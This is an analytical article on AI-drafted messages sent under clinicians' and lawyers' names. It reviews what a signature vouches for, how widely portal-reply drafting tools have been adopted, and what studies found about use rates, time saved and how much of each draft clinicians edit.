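# AI-drafted messages sent under a professional's name

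## What a signature on a drafted message promises

Doctors, nurses, lawyers and other professionals now send many messages that an AI system, the drafting assistant, wrote first. The professional, or signatory, is supposed to read the draft and make any needed changes before sending it under their own name, and is responsible for the message. Researchers have studied the practice most closely in American health care, where patients write to their clinics through a patient portal (a secure website or app) and software now proposes answers to many of their questions. Hospitals also use AI to draft clinic letters and discharge summaries, and lawyers use it for correspondence and court filings.

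### One question, from the portal to the reply

Suppose a 58-year-old woman started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, two months ago. She writes to her doctor through the portal that she has had a dry cough for three weeks, and asks whether she should stop the tablets.

Her message lands in an inbox inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. In one early, fairly typical setup, a small language model first sorts the message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Hers goes under medications. The category determines the prompt, meaning the instructions and material that a second, larger model will receive. Besides her message, the prompt includes only the note from her last visit and a few facts from her chart, such as her name, age and allergies. That setup skipped messages in languages other than English, messages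 with attachments, and messages sent by a relative or other proxy.

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further to follow instructions. From this prompt, it might write a reply that thanks the patient, explains that a dry cough is a common side effect of drugs like hers, asks her not to stop taking the tablets on her own, and offers to discuss an alternative.

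On Wednesday morning the doctor opens the message and finds the draft beside it, with one button to start from the draft and another to start a blank reply. The doctor chooses the draft, cuts the first sentence, adds that a prescription for a different drug is on its way to the pharmacy, and presses send. The patient receives the reply as a message from her doctor. WashU, the university in St. Louis whose medical school shares a record system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, describes nearly the same process in its own clinics and says the AI never sends anything directly to a patient.

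The draft could have contained errors that are easy to miss. It could have included a claim that last month's potassium test was normal when she had no such test. This would be a fabrication, which is content the AI invented. Language models produce fabrications because they generate plausible text, which need not match the chart. The draft could also have left out something the message needed to include, which is an omission. For example, drugs of this class can, rarely, make the lips, tongue or throat swell, which is an emergency, but a reply about the cough can read well without mentioning swelling. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch because there is no wrong word on the page to notice.

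Either mistake becomes a surviving error if the doctor sends the message without correcting it. One reason this may happen is automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs. A doctor who has read forty decent drafts this week will probably skim the next one.

### What a name at the bottom can mean

The patient may take her doctor's name on a message to mean that the words are the doctor's own, that the doctor has judged the content to be true and right for her, or that the doctor will answer for the advice if it turns out badly. When people write their own letters, the signature carries all three meanings and nobody needs to distinguish them. Offices have separated these meanings for as long as they have had secretaries.

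Some doctors dictate their letters, have a secretary type them, and send them with the line "dictated but not read". The doctor is still responsible for the words, but doesn't vouch for the typed copy, because he or she hasn't checked it for errors such as 50 milligrams instead of 15.

A law firm does it the other way round. A junior lawyer writes the letter and a partner signs it. Hardly a word is the partner's own, yet the partner has read it, stands behind it and will take the client's angry call. (A lawyer who signs a court filing also takes on formal duties to the court.)

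A template, such as the standard letter about flu shots, isn't written in any particular person's voice. A committee checked the wording years ago, so whoever signs a copy today vouches for little more than that the letter suits the patient.

A nurse may also answer for the doctor. If a patient writes to Dr. Lee and the nurse replies, "Dr. Lee says you can stop the tablets," the nurse is the one speaking and vouches for having passed the decision on correctly, but the decision remains Dr. Lee's. Clinics arrange this deliberately. A presentation from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes a workflow in which team members handle portal messages within their scope of practice and forward them to clinicians only if needed, with AI drafts as an aid. So a patient who writes to her doctor may well get a reply from someone else, whether or not AI is used.

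In all these arrangements, people are fairly relaxed about who wrote the words, provided somebody competent vouches for them and somebody identifiable will answer for them. A signatory can mean a sentence they did not write if they have read it and agree with it. The exceptions are mostly first-person sentences, such as "I looked at your scan this morning", which are false if the signatory did no such thing, even if the medical advice is sound. But professionals have long signed ordinary advice that someone else worded, and using an AI draft does not make the signature misleading merely because the signatory did not write the text.

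### What changes when the drafter is an AI system

The junior lawyer has a license, a salary and a reputation to lose. If the letter cites the wrong clause, the partner can ask the junior where it came from, and the next letter will probably be better. More important, the junior had those reasons to be careful while drafting, so the partner can count on some of the checking having been done already.

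When a junior drafts a message for a partner to sign, both of them vouch for it. A drafting assistant can't share that responsibility, because nobody can sue it, discipline it or take away its license. If the signatory asks where a sentence came from, the assistant will produce more text, which also needs checking. The signatory therefore has to vouch for the message alone.

The hospital that bought the system and the company that sold it can also face claims, but doctors do not regard the question of liability as settled. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would raise their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% putting them first.

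A template has no license to lose either, but nobody worries about flu-shot letters. The template's text does not change, so the committee's one careful reading covers every later copy. An AI draft is just as unaccountable, but it is new each time. Its content is as unpredictable as the junior's letter, and no human has read it until the signatory opens it.

The other change is that the system writes whether or not anyone asked. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analyzes one deployment in which the software generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A human assistant drafts a reply when asked, or when they think they can help, and otherwise leaves a note saying "not sure about this one," so the boss knows the assistant was unsure. An AI draft gives the signatory no such warning unless the designers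 have built the system to withhold drafts in some cases, so a routine refill request and a frightening symptom can arrive with equally finished replies.

Health systems answer this worry by saying that a clinician must approve each message. "There is no automation without clinician approval," a director at BJC and WashU told the university's news page. This requirement is useful because it keeps a named person answerable for every message. It gives less assurance that the clinician vouches for the content, because they can send a draft with one click without reading it closely, and the recipient cannot tell whether they read it.

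Most clinicians also have not learned how to do this kind of reading. *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026*, a report from the research firm KLAS (Anderson, Beyer and Blauer, 2026), draws on surveys from 12 health organizations that use records software from Epic, the largest American vendor. Fewer than 25% of the clinicians who had taken up AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in using AI-generated content in their work. The figure covers all AI tools, mainly those for note-writing, so it may be different for message drafts. But clinicians at these organizations were happier than average with their software, and it would be surprising if the rest of the country did better.

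### Why the tools spread

Clinics turned to drafting assistants because answering messages had added so much to clinicians' workload. Nearly 90% of US health systems now offer a patient portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and patients use it to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results.

The best measure of the growth comes from Jane Long and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York, who analyzed about 8 billion encounters in a national pool of Epic records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that active patients sent an average of 0.99 messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. (AJMC also calls this a tripling, which overstates the rise.) In the first three months of 2025, 30% of active patients sent at least one message.

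That 153% increase is per patient, and the number of patients grew as well. NYU Langone Health puts Americans with an active Epic record at 94 million in 2020 and 140 million in 2025. Multiplying the number of patients by the messages per patient gives a yearly total of roughly 93 million patient-written messages in 2020 and 350 million in 2025, nearly four times as many. Some of that increase may come from existing patients whose clinics switched to Epic, so the rate per patient is a safer measure of how behavior changed.

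Messages didn't replace other work. Over the same years, office visits rose 17% per patient, and telephone calls fell by only 6%. Clinics also earn little from the replies. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Medicare's billing codes cover portal messages that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. A quick answer about a cough doesn't qualify. Health systems tried dedicated message teams and new routing rules. Then, in April 2023, Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies, and many health systems have since rolled them out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. At a later meeting of Epic's customers, the company's chief executive said that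 150 health systems and medical groups were using the feature, which was producing a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights*.

### How widely clinics use them in 2026

Recent survey figures for the use of AI to draft patient messages range from about a fifth to two fifths, depending on who was surveyed. The largest survey is the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital technology, which ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used its responses from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country, to estimate that 42% used AI to generate portal messages. A smaller 2026 poll of executives at 120 health systems found 36% using AI to draft replies to patients, up 80% in a year,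 as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Growth of 80% to reach 36% implies about 20% in 2025, half of what Richwine and colleagues found for that year. Part of the gap may come from the unit of counting. One large system can own dozens of hospitals, and hospitals that belong to systems adopt AI more readily than independent ones, so the share of hospitals will tend to be higher than the share of systems. The hospital survey also asked about generating portal messages in general, which could include more than replies. It gives the better estimate because it had far more respondents and used national weights. It closed more than a year ago, so the true share is probably higher now.

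Individual doctors lag behind their institutions in adopting AI-drafted messages. In the American Medical Association's survey from January and February 2026, 19% of physicians said they had AI-drafted portal replies in their practice, up from 9% in 2024. A hospital counts as an adopter once it switches the feature on, even if some of its physicians ignore the drafts and so don't count as adopters themselves.

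Most of this drafting runs on a few companies' products. Among the hospitals that generate portal messages with AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% relied solely on the tool from their own records vendor, and a little over half of all hospitals in their sample used Epic. These vendors' choices about what goes into the prompt and how the draft appears on the screen therefore affect a large share of American patients. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The live trials among them also took place mainly in Epic's inbox, while most of the other studies used simulated or anonymized messages. Use has spread abroad as well, and Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe its introduction at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

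For *Epic AI*, KLAS asked leaders at 30 of Epic's customers which of the company's AI tools had made the most difference and which the least. Message drafts came up often in answers to both questions. Some organizations found that the drafts reduced manual work. Others reported that their clinicians spent too long fixing them, especially when the patient's question was complicated.

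## How often professionals use the drafts, and what happens to their time

Epic's customers disagree about whether the drafts save work. Epic's software records when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can work out how often clinicians start from a draft and how long each reply takes. In the American studies that report a use rate, clinicians started most of their replies without the draft and saved little or no detectable time.

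### What the use rate is a share of

The use rate is the share of replies that begin from an AI draft. Researchers calculate it with different denominators, and the choice can change the rate severalfold.

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 messages in a month, and the software drafts replies to 800 of them. The clinicians open 400 of the messages that have drafts, and clerks deal with the others. The clinicians send 200 replies. Of these, 160 are to messages that had a draft, and 40 of those 160 start from the draft.

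| Denominator | Calculation | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts generated | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| Drafts seen by clinicians | 40 of 400 | 10% |
| Replies sent | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Replies to messages that had a draft | 40 of 160 | 25% |

A press release could quote any of the four percentages. The 5% matters to the hospital's budget because the hospital pays to generate all 800 drafts. The 25% is the best guide to whether clinicians find a draft worth using when they have something to write.

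### Two early trials in California

Stanford Health Care ran one of the first live pilots, from July 10 to August 13, 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts. The analysis covered 162 clinicians in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. When a draft was available, they used it for 20% of their replies on average.

That 20% is an average of each clinician's rate, so someone who sent four replies counts as much as someone who sent 400. Pooling everyone's replies gives a lower rate. The average clinician sent 79 replies in the five weeks, had a draft available for 59 of them, and used fewer than nine, or about 14% of the replies with a draft and 11% of all replies. Use also varied widely between jobs. The eight pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants there used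 15%.

Stanford's researchers compared reply times during the pilot with those in the five weeks before it. Clinicians averaged 260 seconds from opening a message to sending the answer before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against time savings, because clinicians used drafts for only about one reply in nine. Even if each draft they used had saved 30 seconds, the overall average would have fallen by little more than three seconds. The change in reply time varied so much among clinicians (its standard deviation was 105 seconds) that the researchers could not have detected an improvement that small.

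*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reported a stronger test from UC San Diego Health that same summer. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer primary care physicians to get the drafts either at once (25) or three weeks later (27), and used 70 colleagues who had not volunteered as a further comparison. Physicians chose which drafts to use, but the researchers analyzed all 10,679 replies, whether or not they started from a draft. The comparison between the two volunteer groups therefore doesn't depend on which messages physicians thought suitable for AI.

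Having drafts available increased the time physicians spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8%, and their replies grew 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. Before the trial, the volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 writing, so the drafts added between five and six seconds of reading and removed about four of writing, which nearly cancel out. The team had planned the trial to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages, and the result makes a cut of that size in writing time unlikely.

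Physicians spend more time reading because they now have both the patient's message and the draft to read. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that some of the extra time may also go to checking the drafts for invented content. If so, that time is part of what gives the physician's signature its value. A physician who sent every draft unread would appear efficient in these logs, even if errors reached patients.

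### Longer studies in New York and across 13 specialties

The New York study followed 75 health professionals for much longer, from October 2023 to August 2024. It covered more than 55,000 patient messages, and staff chose to start with the draft in 19.4% of the cases where the software showed one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. (Some trade coverage turned this into "about a fifth of providers", which is a different claim. Every one of the 75 could have used a draft now and then.)

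The use rate rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the prompts, particularly among physicians. Better prompts probably explain some of the increase, but people may also have become used to the new feature over the ten months. The study had no group that stayed on the old prompts, so it cannot separate the two effects.

Staff who used a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, against 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. That is a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%. But the software drafted an answer to every message, and only about 20 in every 100 received a reply. About four of those replies began from the draft. (The 19.4% must be a share of replies. If staff had used drafts for 19.4% of all messages, nearly every reply would have started from one.)

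If staff use four of every 100 drafts and save 24 seconds on each, they save about a minute and a half. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for just one second would use up that time. Reading a draft takes much longer than a glance. The researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, estimated that it adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, or 27 seconds for a message that takes 20 seconds to read. The logs don't record whether people read the drafts they didn't use, so the total time lost is unknown. But this potential loss explains why the New York team recommends generating drafts only for messages likely to benefit from one. Not drafting replies to most of the messages that need no answer would avoid most of the lost time and keep almost all of the benefit.

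*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a higher mean use rate of 38%. In this pilot, 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 outpatient specialties worked with drafts from OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0 between August 2023 and July 2024. The rate is about twice Stanford's, but the two may not be comparable because the abstract doesn't define the denominator.

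In the pilot, clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff 33%. Using a draft saved an average of 13 seconds per response, but support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three. Clinicians, who used the drafts more, either had other reasons for liking them or believed the drafts saved more time than they did. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found a similar pattern in Groningen, where clinicians chose the draft for 58% of replies but lost as much time reading as they saved writing.

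Some researchers suspect that drafts can take more time than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a project that compared AI drafts with real responses and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. This evidence is indirect, because comparing texts can show how much a doctor would need to change but not how long the changes would take. Deleting a long, useless paragraph takes a second, while correcting one dose may take several minutes in the chart. Studies that timed clinicians at work found that, on average, the drafts saved about as much time as they took, so they may still have slowed clinicians down on many replies.

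### Why Columbia found both longer and shorter waits

The largest study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, covered 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. After the hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, turnaround was 8.6% longer overall but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Yesil (2026) summarizes the results in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, and Overton (2026) reports the same pattern in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*.

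Turnaround here appears to mean the wait between a patient's message and the first response. It includes all the hours when the message sits in the inbox and nobody is working on it, so it can change a great deal while the clinician's own effort stays the same. (The New York researchers also used the word "turnaround", but a median of under six minutes must be mostly working time.)

The two Columbia results can both be true. If patients waited an average of 10 hours before the tool arrived, an 8.6% increase would make that almost 10.9 hours. Suppose clinicians then used drafts for a fifth of their replies, a rate taken from Stanford and New York. If replies with drafts took 8.1 hours and the rest took 11.5, the overall average would be 10.9 hours, and the replies with drafts would be 29.5% faster than the others.

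Those figures, 8.1 hours for replies that used a draft and 11.5 hours for those that didn't, fit two very different explanations. Perhaps all kinds of messages used to take about 10 hours. Drafts may then have cut nearly two hours from the wait when clinicians used them, while replies without drafts became slower for some other reason. Or perhaps clinicians choose drafts for easy messages. If easy messages already took 7.5 hours before the tool was introduced and the others took 10.6, then every kind of reply became 8.6% slower and the drafts saved no time.

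This is probably a selection effect, since clinicians decide which drafts to use, and the messages they choose would have had different waits anyway. One San Diego physician reported using drafts most when covering for colleagues, because patients the physician knew less well "did not need... as customized of a message". The time a reply takes also depends heavily on its subject. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most in total because there were so many of them. If doctors accept drafts for appointment questions and write their own explanations of a scan, replies that use drafts will look faster partly because of their subject.

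Selection can skew comparisons of waiting time even more than comparisons of writing time. A doctor who needs a lab result or a colleague's opinion before answering may leave the message for two days and then write a reply from scratch, because the draft didn't include the new information. That message counts as a slow reply written without the draft, though writing without the draft didn't cause the delay.

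Drafts could also actually shorten the wait for a reply. With a usable draft ready, a doctor with three minutes between patients may answer a message at once instead of that evening. The patient could get an answer hours sooner even if the doctor saves only seconds. So the true effect may well be above zero, but 29.5% is probably too high. A trial could settle the matter by showing drafts for a random half of eligible messages and comparing reply times across all messages in each half, including those where the doctor ignored the draft.

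Yesil attributes the 8.6% increase to extra supervisory steps in the clinicians' work. Based on the San Diego figures, reading drafts probably takes too little time to be the main cause. Five or six extra seconds per message add up to about five minutes over 50 messages, while 8.6% of a 10-hour wait is more than 50 minutes.

A growing queue is a more likely cause. Patients send far more messages than they did in 2020, and a clinic that receives more messages with the same staff will answer them later. The Columbia data cover about 21 months before the tool and only about six after it. Those six months ran from winter into spring, when clinics tend to be busy with respiratory infections. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers who don't adjust for such trends will attribute their effects to the tool.

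The data also come from older technology. Columbia's data end in May 2025, and Stanford's drafts came from GPT-4, which first appeared in early 2023. Newer models may write drafts that need less correction, particularly if they can read more of the chart, but better writing alone would not help with messages that need no reply.

### Work after hours

Many doctors answer portal messages at home in the evening, and health systems hoped that drafts would reduce this. At Columbia, they did not reduce it overall. The share of replies sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

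In Yesil's summary, using a draft was associated with a 3.67-point drop in after-hours replies when patients asked about test results during the day, but a 4.52-point rise when patients wrote outside clinic hours. Yesil's explanation is that drafts help clinicians finish routine questions before they leave, but also make it easier to answer late messages from home.

That may be right, but faster turnaround alone would produce both results. A quicker answer to a 3 p.m. question is more likely to go out before the clinic closes, while a quicker answer to an 8 p.m. question is more likely to go out that night. Anything that makes replies with drafts faster, including a preference for easy messages, will move some work out of the evening and some into it. The after-hours results are also less certain than the turnaround figures because they depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

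Replying to messages in the evening could be good or bad for the doctor. Answering ten in the evening leaves ten fewer for the morning, unless the doctor then spends the morning answering ten others. The logs show when doctors worked, but a health system would have to ask its clinicians whether they wanted to work then.

### Why the work can feel lighter in the same time

Stanford's clinicians reported less burden and exhaustion during the pilot, even though their replies took as long as before. Their average score for the burden of working with the record software fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of their survey comments about time, 12 were positive and one was negative. Across live pilots, Guo and colleagues also found that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

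The simplest explanation is that revising a text can be less tiring than composing one, even if it takes just as long. At the end of a long clinic, a doctor may know what to tell a patient but struggle to say it kindly and plainly. A San Diego physician valued the drafts for adding empathy "without me taking time to type it all out". The physicians there also sent 18% longer replies in roughly the same time. If they had already wanted to write more, they may have felt more productive without finishing any earlier.

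But the improvement at Stanford is suspiciously large. The average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to reduce exhaustion by a sixth. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. There was no comparison group, so the scores could also reflect the novelty of the pilot or clinicians' pleasure that the hospital was finally doing something about the inbox. Some of the relief is probably real, but it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of it came from the drafts.

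AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the clinical note, are a useful comparison. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a small randomized study of scribes in pediatrics. Clinicians' experience and burnout improved, but the time they spent on notes didn't change significantly. Random assignment removes some of the doubts about the Stanford results, but novelty could still explain the improvement, since everyone knew whether they had a scribe.

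In a larger randomized trial covered by the same review, scribes did save time, about 22 minutes of note-writing for every eight hours with patients. Clinicians have to write an often long note for nearly every visit, but most portal messages in New York needed no reply, and many of the others need only a sentence. A drafting assistant is most likely to save time when the professional would otherwise have to write several paragraphs.

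## What professionals change before sending

The use rate includes replies in which the professional started from the draft and then deleted nearly all of it. Researchers measure how much of the draft remains by comparing it with the message the patient received. They usually count matching words, which is easy to do for thousands of messages but is a poor way to tell whether the changes mattered.

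### Measuring the change

Researchers commonly use three measures to compare the draft with the sent message. ROUGE-1, as they use it here, is the share of the draft's words that reappear in the sent message. BLEU-1 is the share of the sent message's words that come from the draft, reduced by a penalty if the message is shorter than the draft. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

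Suppose the draft for the woman with the cough reads: "You should keep taking lisinopril for now. I will send a new prescription on Friday." Here are two ways the doctor might change those 15 words.

| Message sent | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should stop taking lisinopril for now. I will send a new prescription on Friday. | 93% | 93% | 1 |
| Stay on lisinopril for now. Expect a new prescription Friday. | 53% | 49% | 8 |

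The first message and the draft each have 15 words, and 14 of them match. The second message keeps eight of the draft's 15 words, or 53%. Those eight words make up 80% of the ten-word message, but the BLEU-1 score is only 49% because the 80% is multiplied by a penalty for brevity (e raised to the power 1 − 15/10, or about 0.61).

The first edit reverses the advice, but by all three measures the second, which leaves the advice the same, is by far the bigger change. ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 also ignore word order, so "take it before food, not after" and "take it after food, not before" match perfectly.

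### What Dutch doctors kept

In Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used both overlap scores to compare drafts with 919 replies that 100 physicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. Physicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, and according to the abstract, 43% of those used "a large part of the suggested text". That meant a BLEU-1 score of at least 0.1, a low threshold that the researchers describe as a 10% word match. Only 227 replies met it, about a quarter of all 919.

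In those 227, doctors changed little of the text. The median ROUGE-1 score was 0.86, and the median message was 54 words long, compared with 53 for the draft. Replies that doctors wrote from scratch scored 0.16 against the drafts they had ignored. Some overlap is expected, because any two answers to the same question will share some words.

The other 302 replies are harder to interpret. The researchers chose the cutoff partly to catch doctors who had clicked on the draft by mistake and then cleared it. But the median ROUGE-1 score in this group was 0.58, far above the 0.16 for blank replies, so many of these doctors probably kept much of the draft.

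The group's two scores are also inconsistent. If 58% of a typical 50-word draft remains in a 37-word message, BLEU-1 should be around 0.55, but the reported median is 0.01. Variation between messages isn't enough to explain a gap that wide. The software may have scored runs of up to four words, the default in the toolkit the team used. A phrase-based score drops close to zero once an editor has broken up the sentences. If so, the 43% leaves out many doctors who kept much of the draft's wording.

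Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also print one draft beside the reply that replaced it. The draft, a reasonable answer about norovirus, confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending a stool sample after that. The doctor, who knew what the sample was for, opened with sympathy for the stomach flu, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut), and advised waiting four weeks. The doctor also explained what would happen if the result was high.

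Doctors whose replies fell below the cutoff spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page and 74 for those who kept more of the draft. Starting from a draft and then heavily rewriting it looks like the slowest option, though these doctors may also have had harder questions.

Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies, while oncologists did so in 21%. Gynecologists started from it in 69%, but only 27% of those replies cleared the cutoff. Every specialty used the same prompts, which may have suited some clinics' questions better than others'. But the groups were small, and the oncology figures are based on 15 drafts.

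### Editing by hand and by instruction

A doctor can also change a draft by telling the AI what to fix. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, compared this with direct editing in a study of nine eye surgeons at Sankara Eye Hospital in India. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote a third of their answers from scratch, directly edited drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o for another third, and for the rest could change the draft only by typing instructions. As a group, they answered each question once by each of the three methods.

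When the surgeons could edit directly, they changed 34 of the 144 drafts (24%). When they gave instructions instead, they changed 51 (35%), using 134 instructions. Two answers took seven rounds each. One surgeon complained, "I can't give instructions at one go," because each long draft made several points that needed separate fixes.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the changes made by both methods into four types:

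| Type of change | Count |
|---|---|
| Deleting redundant detail | 63 |
| Adding missing or local information | 43 |
| Correcting wrong or ambiguous content | 27 |
| Rewording or restructuring | 9 |

These add up to 142, but the paper reports 84 corrections. The surgeons edited 85 answers, so 84 probably refers to answers, many of which needed more than one change.

Deletions were the most common change because the drafts were long. Surgeons averaged 90 characters per answer when writing from scratch, while the AI drafts were about 355 characters long. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians revising AI-drafted visit notes also cut heavily, deleting about four sentences for every one they replaced.

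The 27 corrections were fewer but more important. The AI answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One surgeon changed this to "Yes, needles are used in a standard way for some steps". Another told the system to remove the first sentence, which deleted the false statement but didn't tell the patient that needles are used. A third surgeon objected to advice to fast for six hours, because cataract patients usually have local anesthesia and need to fast for only two.

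Direct editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, against 52 for writing from scratch. But the 34 answers that surgeons edited averaged 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. The savings came from the drafts they left unchanged, which must have taken about 21 seconds each, enough to read 60 words once with a few seconds left over. A surgeon who performs ten or more of these operations a week can probably judge routine advice that quickly, but couldn't have looked anything up.

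Editing by instruction was slower, at 85 seconds per edited answer, but the surgeons rated it the least mentally demanding of the three methods. This may be the same pattern seen with Stanford's clinicians, whose work felt easier without taking less time. Inexperience probably caused some of the delay, since the surgeons were still learning which instructions worked.

The surgeons changed far fewer drafts than clinicians do in real clinics. Guo and colleagues report a "near-universal need" for edits before sending in live pilots. The questions at Sankara were standard ones, with no patient or chart attached. A reply to a real patient has to account for details such as an upcoming appointment or an allergy to the usual eye drops.

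### Small corrections that add up

A doctor with the calendar open can change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a few seconds. Changing "your scan looks stable" to "your scan shows a small change" also replaces only a few words, but the doctor has to look at the scan first.

That difference probably explains why, in the results Xi reports from Poursoltan and colleagues (2026), interpretation took the most time per message but scheduling took the most in total. In a made-up example, four changes to an interpretation at two minutes each take eight minutes, while 60 scheduling fixes at 10 seconds each take ten minutes.

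Many scheduling fixes might become unnecessary if the drafting assistant could read the appointment calendar. The time doctors spend on interpretation is harder to remove, and clinics should be wary of trying, because reading a scan before describing it is part of the patient's care.

### Estimating edits that nobody made

The Dartmouth project covers far more text than the other studies, but it estimates edits instead of observing them. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and their clinicians. They had language models write new replies to some of the patients' messages, then measured how much each draft differed from a clinician's own reply. No clinician edited or sent any of these drafts, because the hospital system did not allow the team's models to answer live messages. JUCM's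 headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, therefore reports something the study did not observe.

The team used most of the 146,000 exchanges for training and tested on three much smaller sets. The first paired 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent. The second paired 300 real messages with new replies from paid clinicians working without the usual time pressure. The third paired 100 partly synthetic messages with replies that were also specially written. The team tested three small models, which it could run itself, on all three sets. It tested three larger models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) only on the third set, to keep patient data away from outside companies.

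The measure of editing has two levels. At the content level, another language model searches the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply. Content found only in the clinician's reply counts as an expected addition, and content found only in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The theme level is less strict and measures only whether both replies include the same kinds of things, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or arrangements for a visit.

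Suppose a draft makes ten points, the clinician's reply makes five, and two points appear in both. Precision, the share of the draft's points that appear in the reply, is 2/10, or 0.2. Recall, the share of the reply's points that appear in the draft, is 2/5, or 0.4. The final score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.27.

At the content level, the best large model, Gemini with a prompt describing the themes, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret that score as a 26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

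That reduction is measured against a strange baseline, which is deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. In the example, that would take 15 edits. Correcting the draft takes 11 (eight points deleted and three added), or 27% fewer. But a clinician starting from a blank page would need only five additions. If deleting a point takes as much effort as adding one, the draft more than doubles the work. If deleting takes no effort, the draft cuts the work by 40%, from five additions to three. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the draft saves effort.

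The 26% reduction in editing that Dartmouth says can come from adapting AI to individual physicians isn't the effect of adaptation. The theme prompt wasn't tailored to individual physicians, and Gemini already scored 0.23 without it. Claude scored 0.25 without the prompt and 0.22 with it.

Adaptation helped the small models more. The team's method, TADPOLE, uses AI agents, each responsible for one theme, to build pairs of better and worse replies, then trains a model to prefer the better ones. It raised the small models' average score from 0.10 to 0.14 on the real messages with specially written replies, and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the synthetic ones. The relative gains were sizable, but most of each draft still didn't match what the clinician wrote. The best model trained this way scored 0.25 on the synthetic messages, almost as high as Gemini.

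The best models, with a score of 0.26, came about as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician did. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24. Clinicians agreed least about treatment plans and about backup plans for worsening symptoms. Some thought that telling patients what to do if things got worse would burden them more than it helped them. A large share of the expected edits would therefore happen even if a competent colleague had written the draft.

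The drafts did have faults that were not a matter of taste. Without adaptation, the small models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, while clinicians asked in 36% of replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. After training with TADPOLE, the models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

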